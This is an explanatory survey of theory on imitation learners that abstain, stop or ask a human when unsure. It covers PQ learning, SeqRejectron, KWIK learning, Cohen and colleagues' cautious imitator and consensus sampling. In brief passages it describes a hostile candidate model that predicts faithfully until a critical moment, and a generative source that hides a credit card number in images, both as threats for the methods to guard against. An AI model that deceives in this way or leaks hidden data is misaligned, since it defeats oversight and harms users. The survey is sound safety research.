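They also warn that rejections can be unfair. Commercial programs that classify gender from photographs made many more errors on dark-skinned faces, probably because they had trained mostly on light-skinned ones. A program that declined to answer for one group could also do harm, so they recommend collecting more diverse data or not using machine learning at all. An office assistant that passed every request from abroad to the manager would make staff there wait while domestic staff got instant replies.

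### The computing problem

Rejectron relies on a subroutine that takes any set of labelled data and finds the candidate with the fewest errors on it. This problem is intractable even for some very simple classes of candidates.

Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proved that an efficient method for accepting or rejecting whole batches of new cases can be turned into an efficient method for the seemingly harder task of rejecting single cases. The batch method must accept when the distribution has not changed, so when it rejects, it has detected a difference between old and new cases. The proof amplifies this weak signal until it is strong enough to sort individual cases.

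Both tasks are therefore hard for halfspaces, which are rules that decide a case by which side of a flat boundary it falls on. An efficient method for either task would also give an efficient way to learn DNF formulas, which are rules such as "approve if A and B hold, or if C holds without D". No efficient general method for learning these formulas was known when the paper appeared in May 2026.

Klivans and colleagues found that queries let a learner do PQ learning of halfspaces efficiently, without any assumption about either distribution. The learner chooses cases and asks for their correct answers before it sees the new batch.

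Another solution is to assume that the training cases follow a convenient distribution. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives a PQ method for DNF formulas that is only somewhat slower than polynomial time when the training cases are uniformly random bit strings, and the new cases can follow any distribution. Staff requests are not random bits, so this result would not apply to the office assistant.

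### SeqRejectron: stopping at the first disagreement

An imitator makes many decisions in a row, and each one affects what it sees next. Goel and colleagues extended PQ learning to this setting with an algorithm called SeqRejectron. The learner gets demonstrations from the training environment that include the demonstrator's actions. It also gets recordings of the same demonstrator in the new environment, but these show only the contexts, not the actions. For example, dashcam footage from a new city shows the road but not the driver's steering commands.

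The imitator must meet two requirements:

- Completeness means that it rarely stops in the training environment. The share of episodes in which it stops must be at most ε.
- Soundness means that its regret in the new environment, counted up to the moment it stops, is at most ε.

Running Rejectron separately at each step would meet both requirements, but the number of demonstrations would grow with the square of the horizon. A task of 100 steps could need 10,000 times as many as a task of one step. SeqRejectron avoids this by judging whole episodes. For a demonstrator who always acts in the same way in the same context, it works like this:

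1. Find the version space for the recorded actions.
2. Choose any policy from it as the base policy, which will control the imitator's actions.
3. Use the recordings from the new environment to select a small set of other policies from the version space, called validators.
4. Follow the base policy as long as every validator would take the same action, and stop at the first disagreement.

If the base policy is the generous manager's and the strict manager's policy is among the validators, the assistant answers domestic requests and stops at the first foreign one.

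As in the proof for behaviour cloning, the imitator's and demonstrator's costs can differ only after their first disagreement, so an imitator that stops before then has no regret. The learner cannot directly check whether the imitator stops in time, because it does not know the demonstrator's policy. It needs validators that usually stop the imitator in time, whichever policy in the version space is the demonstrator's.

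### Why a few validators are enough

Using the whole version space as validators would be safe but would bring back the low coverage of the unanimity rule. A small set is enough because of a symmetry argument.

Suppose we draw 21 policies independently from the same distribution over the version space, and treat one as the demonstrator and the other 20 as validators. In any episode, the validators stop too late only if the demonstrator disagrees with the base policy before any validator does. Each of the 21 policies is equally likely to be the first to disagree, so the probability of stopping too late is at most 1/21, or just under 5%.

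This argument assumes that the demonstrator comes from the same distribution as the validators. The minimax theorem from game theory removes that assumption. It implies that a single way of drawing 20 validators keeps the expected share of late stops below 5% for every policy in the version space. The number of validators does not depend on episode length or the number of candidates.

### What the theorem guarantees, in numbers

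Let m be the number of demonstrations, n the number of recordings without actions, |Π| the number of candidate policies, and C the highest possible cost of an episode. The designer chooses η, the tolerance for late stops. Leaving out a small term for computational error, the theorem of Goel and colleagues states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

stopping rate in training ≤ Z/m,

regret in the new environment ≤ C × (η + √(2ηZ/n) + 3Z/n),

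where Z = (⌈log₂(5/δ)⌉ × ⌈2/η⌉ + 1) × ln|Π| + ln(5/δ), and the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up.

With a million candidate policies, δ = 0.05 and η = 0.1, the first rounded term is 7, the number of validator sets the algorithm draws and combines. The second is 20, the maximum number of validators in each set. Z is then 141 × 13.8 + 4.6, or about 1,950. With 20,000 demonstrations, the imitator stops in at most about 9.8% of training episodes.

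The regret bound needs more data:

| Recordings without actions | Bound on regret, as a share of C |
|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.53 |
| 200,000 | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.13 |

Even with 20,000 recordings, the theorem would still allow the imitator to incur the highest possible cost in about half of all episodes. More recordings cannot bring the bound below η. Halving η to 0.05 lowers that limit but doubles Z and raises the bound on the stopping rate to about 19%.

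Adding candidates does much less harm than under the unanimity rule. Squaring the number of candidates, from a million to a trillion, only doubles Z. The horizon does not appear in the formulas, but the same conditions apply as for behaviour cloning.

### Demonstrators who vary their choices

If the manager approves half of the early-Friday requests at random, stopping at the first disagreement makes little sense. One candidate may give a 50% chance of approval and another 51%, and it is hard to tell them apart using the records. The version for varying demonstrators therefore changes three steps. The base policy is the candidate that gives the recorded actions the highest probability. The version space includes every candidate whose log loss is close to the base policy's. The imitator stops when small differences have added up to a large one.

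Goel and colleagues measure the differences with the squared Hellinger distance, scaled here to run from 0 to 1. At each step, the imitator computes this distance between the base policy's action probabilities and each validator's. It stops once any validator's running total exceeds a budget θ. The table shows what happens with one validator and θ = 0.1 if the same type of request keeps arriving.

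| Request | Base policy | Validator | Distance per request | Imitator stops at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Friday | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | never |
| Slight disagreement | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.005 | 20th request |
| Overseas course | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.56 | 1st request |

The budget thus responds to epistemic uncertainty and ignores the manager's own variation, as a faithful imitator should.

Under the guarantee for varying demonstrators, halving the bounds takes about 16 times as many demonstrations, compared with four times for a consistent demonstrator. Some of this increase is unavoidable. Goel and colleagues prove that a proper learner, meaning one whose base policy is one of the candidates, needs on the order of 1/ε³ demonstrations in the worst case, even for a one-step task. Halving ε then takes at least eight times as many.

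In their example, the new environment contains only contexts that make up about 2ε of the training data. In each of these contexts, the demonstrator slightly prefers one of two actions. Completeness lets the imitator refuse only about half of these contexts, so it has to learn the preference in the rest. With ε = 0.01, it must tell a 54% preference from a 46% one using only 2% of the records. Detecting such a small preference takes on the order of 1/ε² relevant records, and because relevant records are rare, the total needed is of order 1/ε³. It is not known whether the requirement in general is of order 1/ε³ or 1/ε⁴.

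This version also has no known efficient algorithm. For consistent demonstrators, finding validators reduces to a known learning problem, but that problem may be hard to solve in practice.

### Stopping or handing over

Soundness includes only the costs incurred before the imitator stops, so stopping adds no cost, even for a car that halts in the fast lane of a motorway. Chow's rule, in contrast, assigns a cost c to every abstention. Here, only completeness discourages stopping, and it applies to the training environment.

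Goel and colleagues therefore also analyse permanently handing control to the demonstrator. Switched regret compares the cost of the whole episode, including the demonstrator's part, with the cost if the demonstrator had been in control throughout. It includes harm that the imitator causes before the handover but that appears only afterwards, as when a wrong turn makes the rest of the trip longer. If a consistent demonstrator takes over before the imitator first departs from what the demonstrator would have done, the switched regret is zero because the demonstrator is in the same situation as if it had been in control from the start.

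For varying demonstrators, the bound on switched regret can be better than the bound on stopped regret. If the demonstrator's random choices have little effect on the total cost, halving the switched-regret bound takes roughly eight times as many demonstrations instead of 16. The analysis assumes that the demonstrator can take over at any time at no cost. This is more realistic for a driver who is already watching the road than for an office manager in a meeting.

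### When no candidate matches the demonstrator

If the demonstrator's policy is not among the candidates, the version space may be empty or may contain no policy that acts as the demonstrator would in the new environment. In this case, Goel and colleagues let validators disagree with some of the recorded actions, at a penalty. Let Δ be the chance that the best candidate departs from a consistent demonstrator at least once in an episode, in whichever environment this is more likely. The bounds on stopping and regret are of order √Δ even with unlimited data.

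For Δ = 1%, setting both the number of validators and the penalty to 7 bounds the stopping rate at about 61% and regret at about 58% of C. These bounds are too weak to be of much practical use. If Δ is 0.01%, suitable settings bring both bounds down to about 6%. Long episodes make a low Δ hard to achieve. For example, a candidate with an independent 0.1% chance of error at each step departs from the demonstrator in about 10% of 100-step episodes.

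For single predictions, a better proof could not remove the square root. Goldwasser and colleagues show that no learner can guarantee that both errors and rejections fall below the order of the square root of the best candidate's error rate. The sharper analysis by Chandrasekaran and colleagues still allows a large loss. If the best candidate is wrong on 1% of cases in each distribution and the learner may reject 10% of old cases, their bound on errors in the new distribution is about 21%.

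The method also works when different people provide the demonstrations and the recordings. One expert might drive a simulated car while the dashcam footage comes from many drivers. The method then requires at least one candidate that closely matches both the expert in the simulator and the recorded drivers on the road.

### Recordings from a place the imitator has not yet worked

SeqRejectron needs recordings of the demonstrator in the new environment. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that these may not exist before the imitator starts work there. When a foreign office opens, for example, the manager has not yet handled any of its requests. After she has handled thousands, her replies are usually on file with the requests, and the assistant can train on them directly.

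The method fits better where contexts are easy to record but actions are not, as with dashcams. It could also suit cases where no one is allowed to label the new data. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of an online platform that trains a classifier on public messages but cannot have anyone label private ones for privacy reasons.

Even with recordings, the guarantee applies only to the average over episodes. If a vase appears in one coffee-making episode in 10,000, the validators may all miss it, and the bound on regret would still hold. This gap is serious when the most important mistakes are rare.

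### How often it will stop

The theorem does not limit how often the imitator stops in the new environment. A limit exists only if the two environments are similar:

stopping rate in the new environment ≤ Z/m + total variation distance between the demonstrator's sequences of contexts in the two environments.

Because the formula compares whole sequences, a small change in individual requests can have a large effect. Suppose 1% of requests now come from abroad and an episode consists of 100 independent requests. About 63% of episodes then contain at least one foreign request, so the distance is 0.63. Adding the earlier 9.8% for the training environment gives a limit of 73% on the stopping rate. If the assistant stops at every foreign request, it will stop in at least 63% of episodes, even though it could have answered 99% of the requests. An assistant that could ask about the foreign request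 and then continue would lose much less.

### Abstaining when the aim is a good outcome

Disagreement between policies can also guide abstention when the aim is good results rather than imitation. In *Policy Learning with Abstention*, Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026) consider records of which of two treatments each patient received and how well it worked. Their method uses half of the data to find the policy with the best estimated results and others that are nearly as good. It then modifies each of these policies to abstain wherever the policy disagrees with the best one, and uses the other half of the data to choose one of the modified policies.

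An abstention is scored as the average result of the two treatments plus a bonus p. If one treatment cures 62% of patients of a certain type and the other cures 58%, choosing at random cures 60%. If p is 5 percentage points, abstaining counts as 65%, which is higher than either treatment. The bonus is realistic only if the doctor or default that takes over does better than choosing at random by at least p.

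With the bonus, the bound on regret relative to the best policy that never abstains shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so doubling the number of records halves it. Without the bonus or extra assumptions, halving the bound generally takes four times as many records. The bound with the bonus also grows in proportion to 1/p, so a very small bonus gives little benefit.

The method assumes that the records include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the result. It also assumes that every type of patient had a fixed minimum chance of receiving each treatment. The second assumption excludes the coffee robot's problem, because no type of patient is missing from the records. Sawarni and colleagues show that abstaining can protect against small shifts in the data, but their guarantee does not cover an entirely new context.

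## Proofs for a learner that may keep asking the person

When a learner can query the demonstrator and then continue, proofs have to bound the number of questions as well as the number of mistakes.

### Accurate answers or "I don't know"

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) introduced KWIK learning, a framework named after the title's initials. At each step, the learner sees a case and must either answer accurately or reply "I don't know". After an "I don't know", it sees the right answer. A run fails if any answer is inaccurate, and the chance of failure must be at most δ. The number of "I don't know" replies must also stay below a fixed limit.

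These guarantees hold even if an adversary chooses the cases, so new cases don't have to resemble old ones, and the learner's actions may affect what it sees next.

The simplest KWIK method suits a finite set of candidates and a consistent demonstrator. It follows the unanimity rule, but where the candidates disagree it asks, and then discards every candidate that the reply contradicts. Suppose the assistant considers four rules that the manager might follow for travel requests, and she in fact approves trips under £1,000:

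| Request | Approve all | Approve under £1,000 | Approve within Europe | Refuse all | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £600, Europe | yes | yes | yes | no | Assistant asks, manager approves |
| £800, Europe | yes | yes | yes | discarded | Assistant approves |
| £1,500, Europe | yes | no | yes | discarded | Assistant asks, manager refuses |
| £700, Asia | discarded | yes | discarded | discarded | Assistant approves |

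Every question removes at least one candidate, so an assistant that starts with four candidates asks at most three questions. Here it needed only two, and it answered the £800 request correctly while three candidates were still possible.

A learner can also handle some infinite sets of candidates. Suppose the manager grants a fixed allowance per night plus a fixed allowance per meal, and the assistant knows neither amount. The manager tells the assistant that two nights and three meals come to £260, and that one night and one meal come to £120. The assistant can work out every other total from these two answers. Li and colleagues show that a learner needs at most d answers for a rule of this kind with d unknown amounts.

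However, banning mistakes can greatly increase the number of questions a learner must ask. Suppose the manager approves a request only if it meets certain conditions, and the assistant doesn't know which of 40 possible conditions matter. A learner that refuses a request whenever it is unsure will make at most 41 mistakes. A KWIK learner may have to ask on the order of a million questions, because the number can grow as 2^(n/2) for n conditions. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (2010) studies learners that may make a few mistakes in order to ask fewer questions.

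Hanneke, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Active Apprenticeship Learning*, worked out the fewest questions a learner can ask if it may act alone only when its action is certain to be optimal. This number depends on the eluder dimension of the candidate set, roughly the length of the longest series of contexts in which the earlier answers never determine the next one.

*Reliable prediction* discusses KWIK as a way to predict a person's answers only where the predictions are reliable. It also notes that learners that choose their own questions may ask people about weird cases. A KWIK learner avoids this problem because it asks only about the case it has been given.

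### Why elimination fails when the demonstrator varies

If one candidate assigns a 70% chance to the manager approving a request and another assigns 50%, no single reply rules out either. The assistant has to collect enough replies to tell them apart.

Li and colleagues' method takes 738 questions to estimate the approval rate for one type of request to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. They also give a method for choosing between two learners that make different predictions. It queries the person whenever the predictions are too far apart, keeps a running total of each learner's squared errors, and eventually drops the learner with the larger total. For an accuracy of 10 percentage points and δ = 0.05, the comparison can take about 3,300 questions.

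Even then, the assistant's probabilities may stay slightly wrong indefinitely, since KWIK only requires them to be within a fixed tolerance. Over an endless series of requests, these small errors can add up without limit. Hanneke and colleagues also allow for noisy replies, but they assume the noise obscures a single correct action. That assumption fails for a manager who deliberately approves half of all early-Friday requests.

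### Acting on the lowest plausible probability

Cohen and colleagues designed an imitator for demonstrators whose decisions vary. Each candidate policy starts with a prior weight, and the weights add up to 1. When the manager makes a decision, the assistant multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability it gave that decision, then rescales the weights to add up to 1 again, which gives the posterior weights. The assistant's own actions don't change the weights, so it never treats its own approvals as evidence about the manager.

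At each step, the imitator does the following:

1. Rank the candidates by posterior weight.
2. Keep every candidate whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the candidates ranked above it. These candidates form the top set.
3. For each action, find the lowest probability that any candidate in the top set gives it, and take the action with that probability.
4. Use whatever probability is left over to query the demonstrator, who then chooses the action.

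The imitator takes action a by itself with probability min π(a), where the minimum is over the policies π in the top set. It queries the person with the remaining probability, θ = 1 − Σ min π(a), where the sum is over all actions.

The number α is between 0 and 1, and a smaller α makes the imitator more cautious. Suppose four candidates have weights of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02. With α = 0.1, only the top two stay, because the third candidate's weight of 0.08 is less than a tenth of 0.98, the combined weight of the top three. With α = 0.05, the third candidate stays as well, and with α = 0.01 all four do.

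Now suppose that the top set contains two candidates. One gives the manager a 0.7 chance of approving and a 0.3 chance of refusing, and the other gives 0.5 to each. The lowest probabilities are 0.5 for approving and 0.3 for refusing. These add up to 0.8, so the assistant queries with probability 0.2. The table compares this case with others from earlier:

| Request | Chance of approval under the two candidates | Assistant approves | Assistant refuses | Assistant asks |
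|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Friday | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Moderate disagreement | 0.70 and 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Overseas course | 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Foreign office, generous or strict manager | 1 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The assistant can go a long time without asking and then start again. If the candidates are the generous and strict managers, it may answer domestic requests alone for years, but it is certain to ask about the first request from abroad.

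As long as the true policy is in the top set, the imitator is never more likely to take an action by itself than the demonstrator is to take it. If any candidate in the top set gives an action zero probability, the imitator never takes that action by itself. For example, if one candidate in the coffee robot's top set never breaks vases, the robot will not break one unless the demonstrator chooses to.

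The use of a minimum comes from an earlier agent that Cohen and Hutter describe in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). That agent pursues rewards instead of copying a person, and it judges each plan by its worst plausible outcome. They expect such an agent to do modestly better than a human mentor, but they argue for this only informally.

### Why a world without resets is harder

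Earlier proofs about imitation assume that the task restarts after each episode. A learner that drives a car, for example, gets a new car after each crash. The learner can treat its episodes as independent samples from the same distribution, which makes learning much easier. Cohen and colleagues cite work by Judah and colleagues on tasks of T steps, where a learner that chooses when to ask needs on the order of T × log(T³/ε) answers. For 100 steps and ε = 0.1, that is about 1,600 answers, ignoring constant factors.

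An imitator driving a car that cannot be replaced has only one run, and because the context is the whole history, no context occurs twice. The imitator's errors must stay small from the start, not just eventually, if events are to unfold as they would have under the demonstrator. A sufficiently accurate simulator would allow restarts, but for many real environments nobody can build one.

### Fewer questions and a growing resemblance

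Cohen and colleagues prove their results for a single endless run, with almost no assumptions about the environment. Let w be the prior weight of the demonstrator's true policy, let |A| be the number of possible actions, and let

S = |A| × (24/w + 12) / α³.

Their limit on querying is that

expected value of the sum of θ³ over all steps ≤ S.

Because this sum is finite even over an endless run, the query probability must shrink towards zero. The total number of queries can still be infinite. If the query probability at step t were 1/√t, for example, the sum of cubes would be about 2.6, but the assistant would ask about 200 questions in the first 10,000 steps (2%) and about 2,000 in the first million (0.2%).

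The cube appears because the imitator learns only when it asks. If it saw all of the demonstrator's decisions, the sum of the squares of θ would be finite. But it sees each decision only with probability θ, which adds another factor of θ to each term.

An imitator could also ask few questions by wrongly discarding the true policy. Cohen and colleagues therefore prove that

probability that the true policy stays in the top set forever ≥ 1 − α/w.

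The proof tracks the reciprocal of the true policy's posterior weight. It starts at 1/w, where w is the policy's prior weight, and does not rise on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α/w. With w = 0.001 and α = 0.00001, the posterior weight always stays above α with probability at least 99%.

If the true policy does stay in the top set, the imitator converges to the demonstrator. At each step, add up the differences between the demonstrator's probability for each action and the probability that the imitator takes it unaided. This gap is never larger than θ, because the imitator underestimates probabilities and spends exactly the missing amount on querying. It follows that

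expected value of the sum of gap³ over all steps ≤ S / (1 − α/w).

In the case of moderate disagreement, if the true probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, the gap is 0.2, the same as the query probability.

### Keeping unlikely events unlikely

A sales representative's employer cares about what happens to clients as well as how closely an imitator's emails match the representative's. Results about such events require a condition Cohen and colleagues call fairness, which means that an action has the same consequences whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it. The condition would fail for the office assistant if staff argued with automated refusals but accepted the manager's, or if the manager made different decisions because she knew which earlier replies had come from the assistant.

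Under fairness, and with the true policy in the top set, every action satisfies

probability when the imitator is in charge ≤ (1 + θ) × probability under the demonstrator.

This includes actions that the demonstrator chooses in reply to a query. With moderate disagreement, if the true probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, a refusal happens with probability 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.36, which is 1.2 times 0.3.

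These factors multiply over time. If the query probabilities added up to at most 3 in every possible run, the product of the factors would never exceed e³, or about 20. A disaster with a one-in-a-million chance under the demonstrator would have a chance of at most about 20 in a million under the imitator. An event that could never happen under the demonstrator could happen under the imitator only in runs where the imitator loses the true policy, and those runs have a total probability of at most α/w.

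Cohen and colleagues also bound how much the probability distributions of events under the imitator and under the demonstrator differ, as measured by KL divergence. The bound grows with t^(2/3), where t is the number of steps. A run 1,000 times as long has a bound only about 100 times as high, so the average divergence per step can fall.

For individual bad events the guarantee is weaker, because the limit on querying holds only on average. A bad event could belong to an unusual run in which the imitator asks questions for far longer than expected. Let p be the probability of the event under the demonstrator, and let P be the probability that it happens under the imitator while the true policy stays in the top set. The proof shows that

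P × exp(−(t²S/P)^(1/3)) ≤ p.

As p shrinks to zero, P must too, but very slowly. For two actions, two candidates with equal prior weights, α = 0.01 and a run of 100 steps, S is 120 million. The formula then guarantees that the imitator's probability is below 1% only if the demonstrator's probability starts with more than 21,000 zeros after the decimal point.

For short runs, the multiplication rule alone gives a better bound. Since θ is at most 1, each step can at most double the probability, so 100 steps can raise it by a factor of at most about 10³⁰. A demonstrator's probability below 10⁻³³ is then small enough. In this example, the theorem improves on repeated doubling only in runs of more than about 36 billion steps. The theorem is valuable mainly because it shows that such a guarantee is possible without resets.

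### The travel agency

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on a simulated version of their travel agent, who serves three clients. For each restaurant recommendation, she decides whether the restaurant should have plenty of vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities and an interior that photographs well. For each client, she says yes to each of these four features with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1. These twelve probabilities, each with three possible values, give 3¹² = 531,441 candidate policies, including the true one.

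A client leaves once the recommendations are more than 100 times as likely under some other set of probabilities as under the right one. A client who always wants a restaurant with a Michelin star leaves after a single recommendation without one.

With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator ran for 32,768 steps in each of 20 simulations. It queried the agent about 487 times per run on average, and no client left. On average, three steps in eight require a recommendation, so the agent made only about 4% of the recommendations herself.

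The imitator is cautious. After 1,000 steps in one run, the leading candidate gave a certain combination of features a probability of 0.22 for the second client. The imitator used 0.11, the lowest value in the top set, even though one of the candidates with that value was about four million times less likely than the leader.

The theorem's bound is far looser than the experimental result. There are 17 possible actions (16 combinations of features, plus doing nothing). If every candidate has the same prior weight, S is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The sum of cubed query probabilities over 32,768 steps cannot exceed 32,768, so the theorem gives no useful bound for this example. The true sum was probably below 500, because the cube of a probability is never larger than the probability.

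Because of this gap, the theorem does not explain why the imitator did so well. The simulation is also an easy case because the same three clients keep coming back. It mainly tests how fast the imitator learns and does not test what it does in a new context.

### The price of a large set of candidates

α is hard to choose because it should be a few orders of magnitude below w, the prior weight of the true policy, and nobody knows which policy that is. If α is larger than w, the true policy is no longer guaranteed to stay in the top set. If α is much too small, the imitator keeps far-fetched candidates in the top set and asks too often.

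Since α has to shrink with w, the limit on querying grows with roughly the fourth power of 1/w. Doubling the number of equally weighted candidates therefore multiplies the limit by about 16. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence disappointing and do not know whether a better proof could remove it.

They suggest letting the demonstrator make all the decisions at first, then using the posterior weights as the new prior. If half the candidates confidently predict one action and half another, a single decision nearly doubles the true policy's weight. At that rate, 19 decisions would be enough for half a million candidates. But in the worst case, each decision rules out only one candidate. Even if the initial period raised w to 0.5 in the travel example, S would still be about 10¹² with α = 0.001.

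The proofs also assume realizability, meaning that the true policy is among the candidates. In theory, the designers can nearly guarantee this by including every computer program that computes a policy and giving shorter programs more weight. But a policy whose shortest program has 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, has a prior weight of around 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and the corresponding limit on querying has more than 1,200 digits. A smaller set of candidates lowers the limit but makes it more likely that the true policy is missing.

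If no candidate matches the manager, the assistant can settle on a wrong one. Suppose she approves 90% of a certain type of request, but the only candidates approve 70% and 50%. Her replies gradually favour the 70% candidate until it is the only one in the top set. The assistant then stops asking and approves 70% of these requests from then on. It cannot notice the error, because it learns only from queries.

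If the true policy is not among the candidates, a learner that eliminates candidates may find this out when the demonstrator is consistent, because a reply can rule out the last candidate. Li and colleagues left this case as an open problem. Cohen and colleagues think it plausible that if the best available candidate makes a bad event unlikely, the imitator will too, but they have not proved it.

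Li and Zhang prove guarantees in *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* for a learner that queries an expert whose policy may not be among those the learner can choose from. The learner needs sample contexts from a distribution that covers a wide range of possible situations, and an assistant about to receive its first foreign requests has no such sample.

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) considers questions with several acceptable answers. It makes an assumption about which answers can count as correct, but none about how the demonstrator chooses among them. The approach suits an assistant that only needs to give an acceptable reply, but it doesn't reproduce the manager's own pattern of choices.

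### Tighter bounds and cheaper methods

Newer bounds on the number of queries are much smaller, but they bring back fixed episodes. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) studies learners whose candidates are estimates of how good each action is. For some sets of candidates, the number of queries that suffices is, up to logarithmic factors,

H³ × Q² × log(N/δ) / ε²,

where H is the length of an episode, Q is the largest possible value of an action, N measures the size of the candidate set and ε is the permitted error. Doubling N adds only a little to this number, while the limit of Cohen and colleagues would grow sixteenfold. Doubling the length of an episode multiplies it by at least eight, so the bound gives no finite number for a run that never ends.

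*Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) offers a practical rule for the same episodic setting. The learner queries the expert only in states under-represented in its labelled data, and training stops when the learner has used up a budget of queries or steps.

The minimum rule has no known practical version for large models. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), which proposes the imitator as a base for reinforcement learning, calls the rule intractable and treats a workable approximation as an open question. An ensemble could stand in for the top set, but the paper advises against this where catastrophes are possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant possibility. There is also dispute over how well the minimum guards against a hostile candidate that predicts faithfully until a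 critical moment.

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, solve part of the computing problem. A model that writes text has far too many possible replies for anyone to calculate the minimum for each one. Their method starts from k models, picks one at random and draws a reply from it. It then computes the probability that each of the k models gives to this one reply, and accepts the reply with probability

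average of the s lowest probabilities / average of all k probabilities.

If the method rejects the reply, it draws again, and it abstains after R failed rounds. With s = 1 and R = 1, this is exactly the minimum rule. For the candidates with approval probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, the method draws an approval 60% of the time and accepts it five times in six, so it approves with probability 0.5.

With R rounds, the chance of an unsafe reply is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models, whatever the other models do and whichever replies count as unsafe. More rounds reduce abstention but weaken this guarantee. For the two candidates above, with s = 1, three rounds would cut the abstention rate from 20% to 0.8% but triple the limit on risk.

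Kalai and colleagues tried the method on 30 image requests with three sources, one of which hid a credit card number in its pictures. Choosing a source at random would return such a picture a third of the time. With s = 2, the method never returned one. It abstained on 37% of requests with one round and on none with four. The test was deliberately simple, in that the hostile source always produced a picture that the other two would almost never generate.

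Consensus sampling needs models that often give similar probabilities to the same reply. Two language models may both approve a trip but word the email differently, and the overlap between their probabilities can shrink exponentially as replies get longer. An assistant that only had to choose between approving and refusing would abstain much less often.

The method also doesn't learn, so someone still has to supply a set of models that includes a good approximation of the manager. An assistant could ask her whenever it abstains and retrain on her answer, but the guarantee covers only one request at a time, and Kalai and colleagues leave repeated interactions for future work.

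## Proofs that rest on similarity to familiar situations

The query rules described so far use disagreement among candidates to detect an unfamiliar context. A learner can instead measure how far the current context is from contexts where it already knows the demonstrator's answer.

### Heaven or Hell

Suppose a learner must choose between two actions that it has never tried. One leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 on every later step. The other leads to a state that gives 0 and that the learner can never leave, so it cannot find the right action by trial and error. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Swapping the two actions gives a second environment that looks identical until the learner has chosen. In at least one of the two environments, the learner picks the wrong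 action with probability at least a half, so it can expect to lose about 500 in reward over 1,000 steps.

Most guarantees for trial-and-error learning exclude this case by assuming that the environment resets, or that the learner can get from any state to any other. Others measure only how well the learner acts from wherever it has ended up. By that standard, a learner in Hell is successful, since no action there would do better. Kosoy (2019) gave an earlier version of the problem in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* and pointed out that algorithms designed to meet this standard in sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

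A mentor who knows the way to Heaven solves the problem with one answer, but the learner also needs to know where else an answer applies. No two office requests are exactly alike, so an assistant that trusted each answer only in an identical context would have to ask about every request.

### Local generalisation

Plaut and colleagues assume that an answer for one context is nearly as good in a similar one, which they call local generalisation. Let μ(s, a) be the chance of avoiding disaster after action a in context s. For any two contexts s and s′, the assumption is that

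|μ(s, mentor's action in s) − μ(s, mentor's action in s′)| ≤ L × distance between s and s′,

where L is a fixed number. Suppose travel requests differ only in price and L is 0.01 per £100. If the assistant gives an £800 request the answer that the manager gave to a £600 one, it adds at most 0.02 to the risk of disaster.

The assumption limits the harm a borrowed answer can do, but it doesn't limit how often the manager's answer changes. A manager with a £1,000 limit approves £990 and refuses £1,010. This fits the assumption if wrongly approving £1,010 does little harm, but not if a ruinous fine applies from £1,000 upwards. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, the encoding (the list of numbers that describes each context) would have to place the two spots far apart.

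*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows that a more familiar condition implies local generalisation. Suppose the mentor always takes the best action, and the payoff of each action changes by at most L per unit of distance. In s′, the mentor's action is at least as good as the action that is best for s. Moving from s′ to s changes the payoff of each action by at most L times the distance, so in s the mentor's action from s′ is worse than the best action by at most twice that amount.

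### Why the mentor's policy must also be simple

Similarity alone does not make a learner safe. Suppose each request is a random point on a line from 0 to 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section one of two actions is safe, and knowing which one is safe there doesn't help predict which is safe in any other section. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section and riskiest in the middle. With L = 1, the wrong action's average risk is 1 in 40,000.

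A learner that asks 100 questions over a million steps has to guess in at least 99% of the sections. About half of its guesses are wrong, and the accumulated risk leaves it with about a 4 in a million chance of avoiding disaster. The mentor would have avoided disaster with certainty. The theorem of Plaut, Zhu and Russell generalises this example by showing that if the share of steps on which the learner asks a question shrinks to zero as runs get longer, the worst-case probability of disaster approaches 1.

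The mentor's policy must therefore come from a known class of limited complexity. One measure of complexity is the VC dimension, the largest number of contexts for which the class can produce every combination of yes and no answers. The class of policies that set a single spending limit has a VC dimension of 1, since no such limit approves an expensive trip and refuses a cheaper one. The class of policies in the example above has a VC dimension of 10,000.

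Simplicity alone is not enough either. Suppose the manager says yes in only one of the 10,000 sections, and any wrong answer is fatal. Policies that say yes in a single interval have a VC dimension of only 2. But a learner that can ask 100 questions has at most a 1% chance of finding that section, and about 100 of the million requests will fall in it.

### Asking when the nearest precedent is too far away

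The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues relies on both assumptions. At each step it does the following:

1. A standard learner proposes an action by a weighted random choice among candidate policies.
2. The algorithm finds the nearest context on file in which the mentor chose that same action.
3. If the distance is more than a threshold ε, it asks the mentor, takes her action and files the answer.
4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

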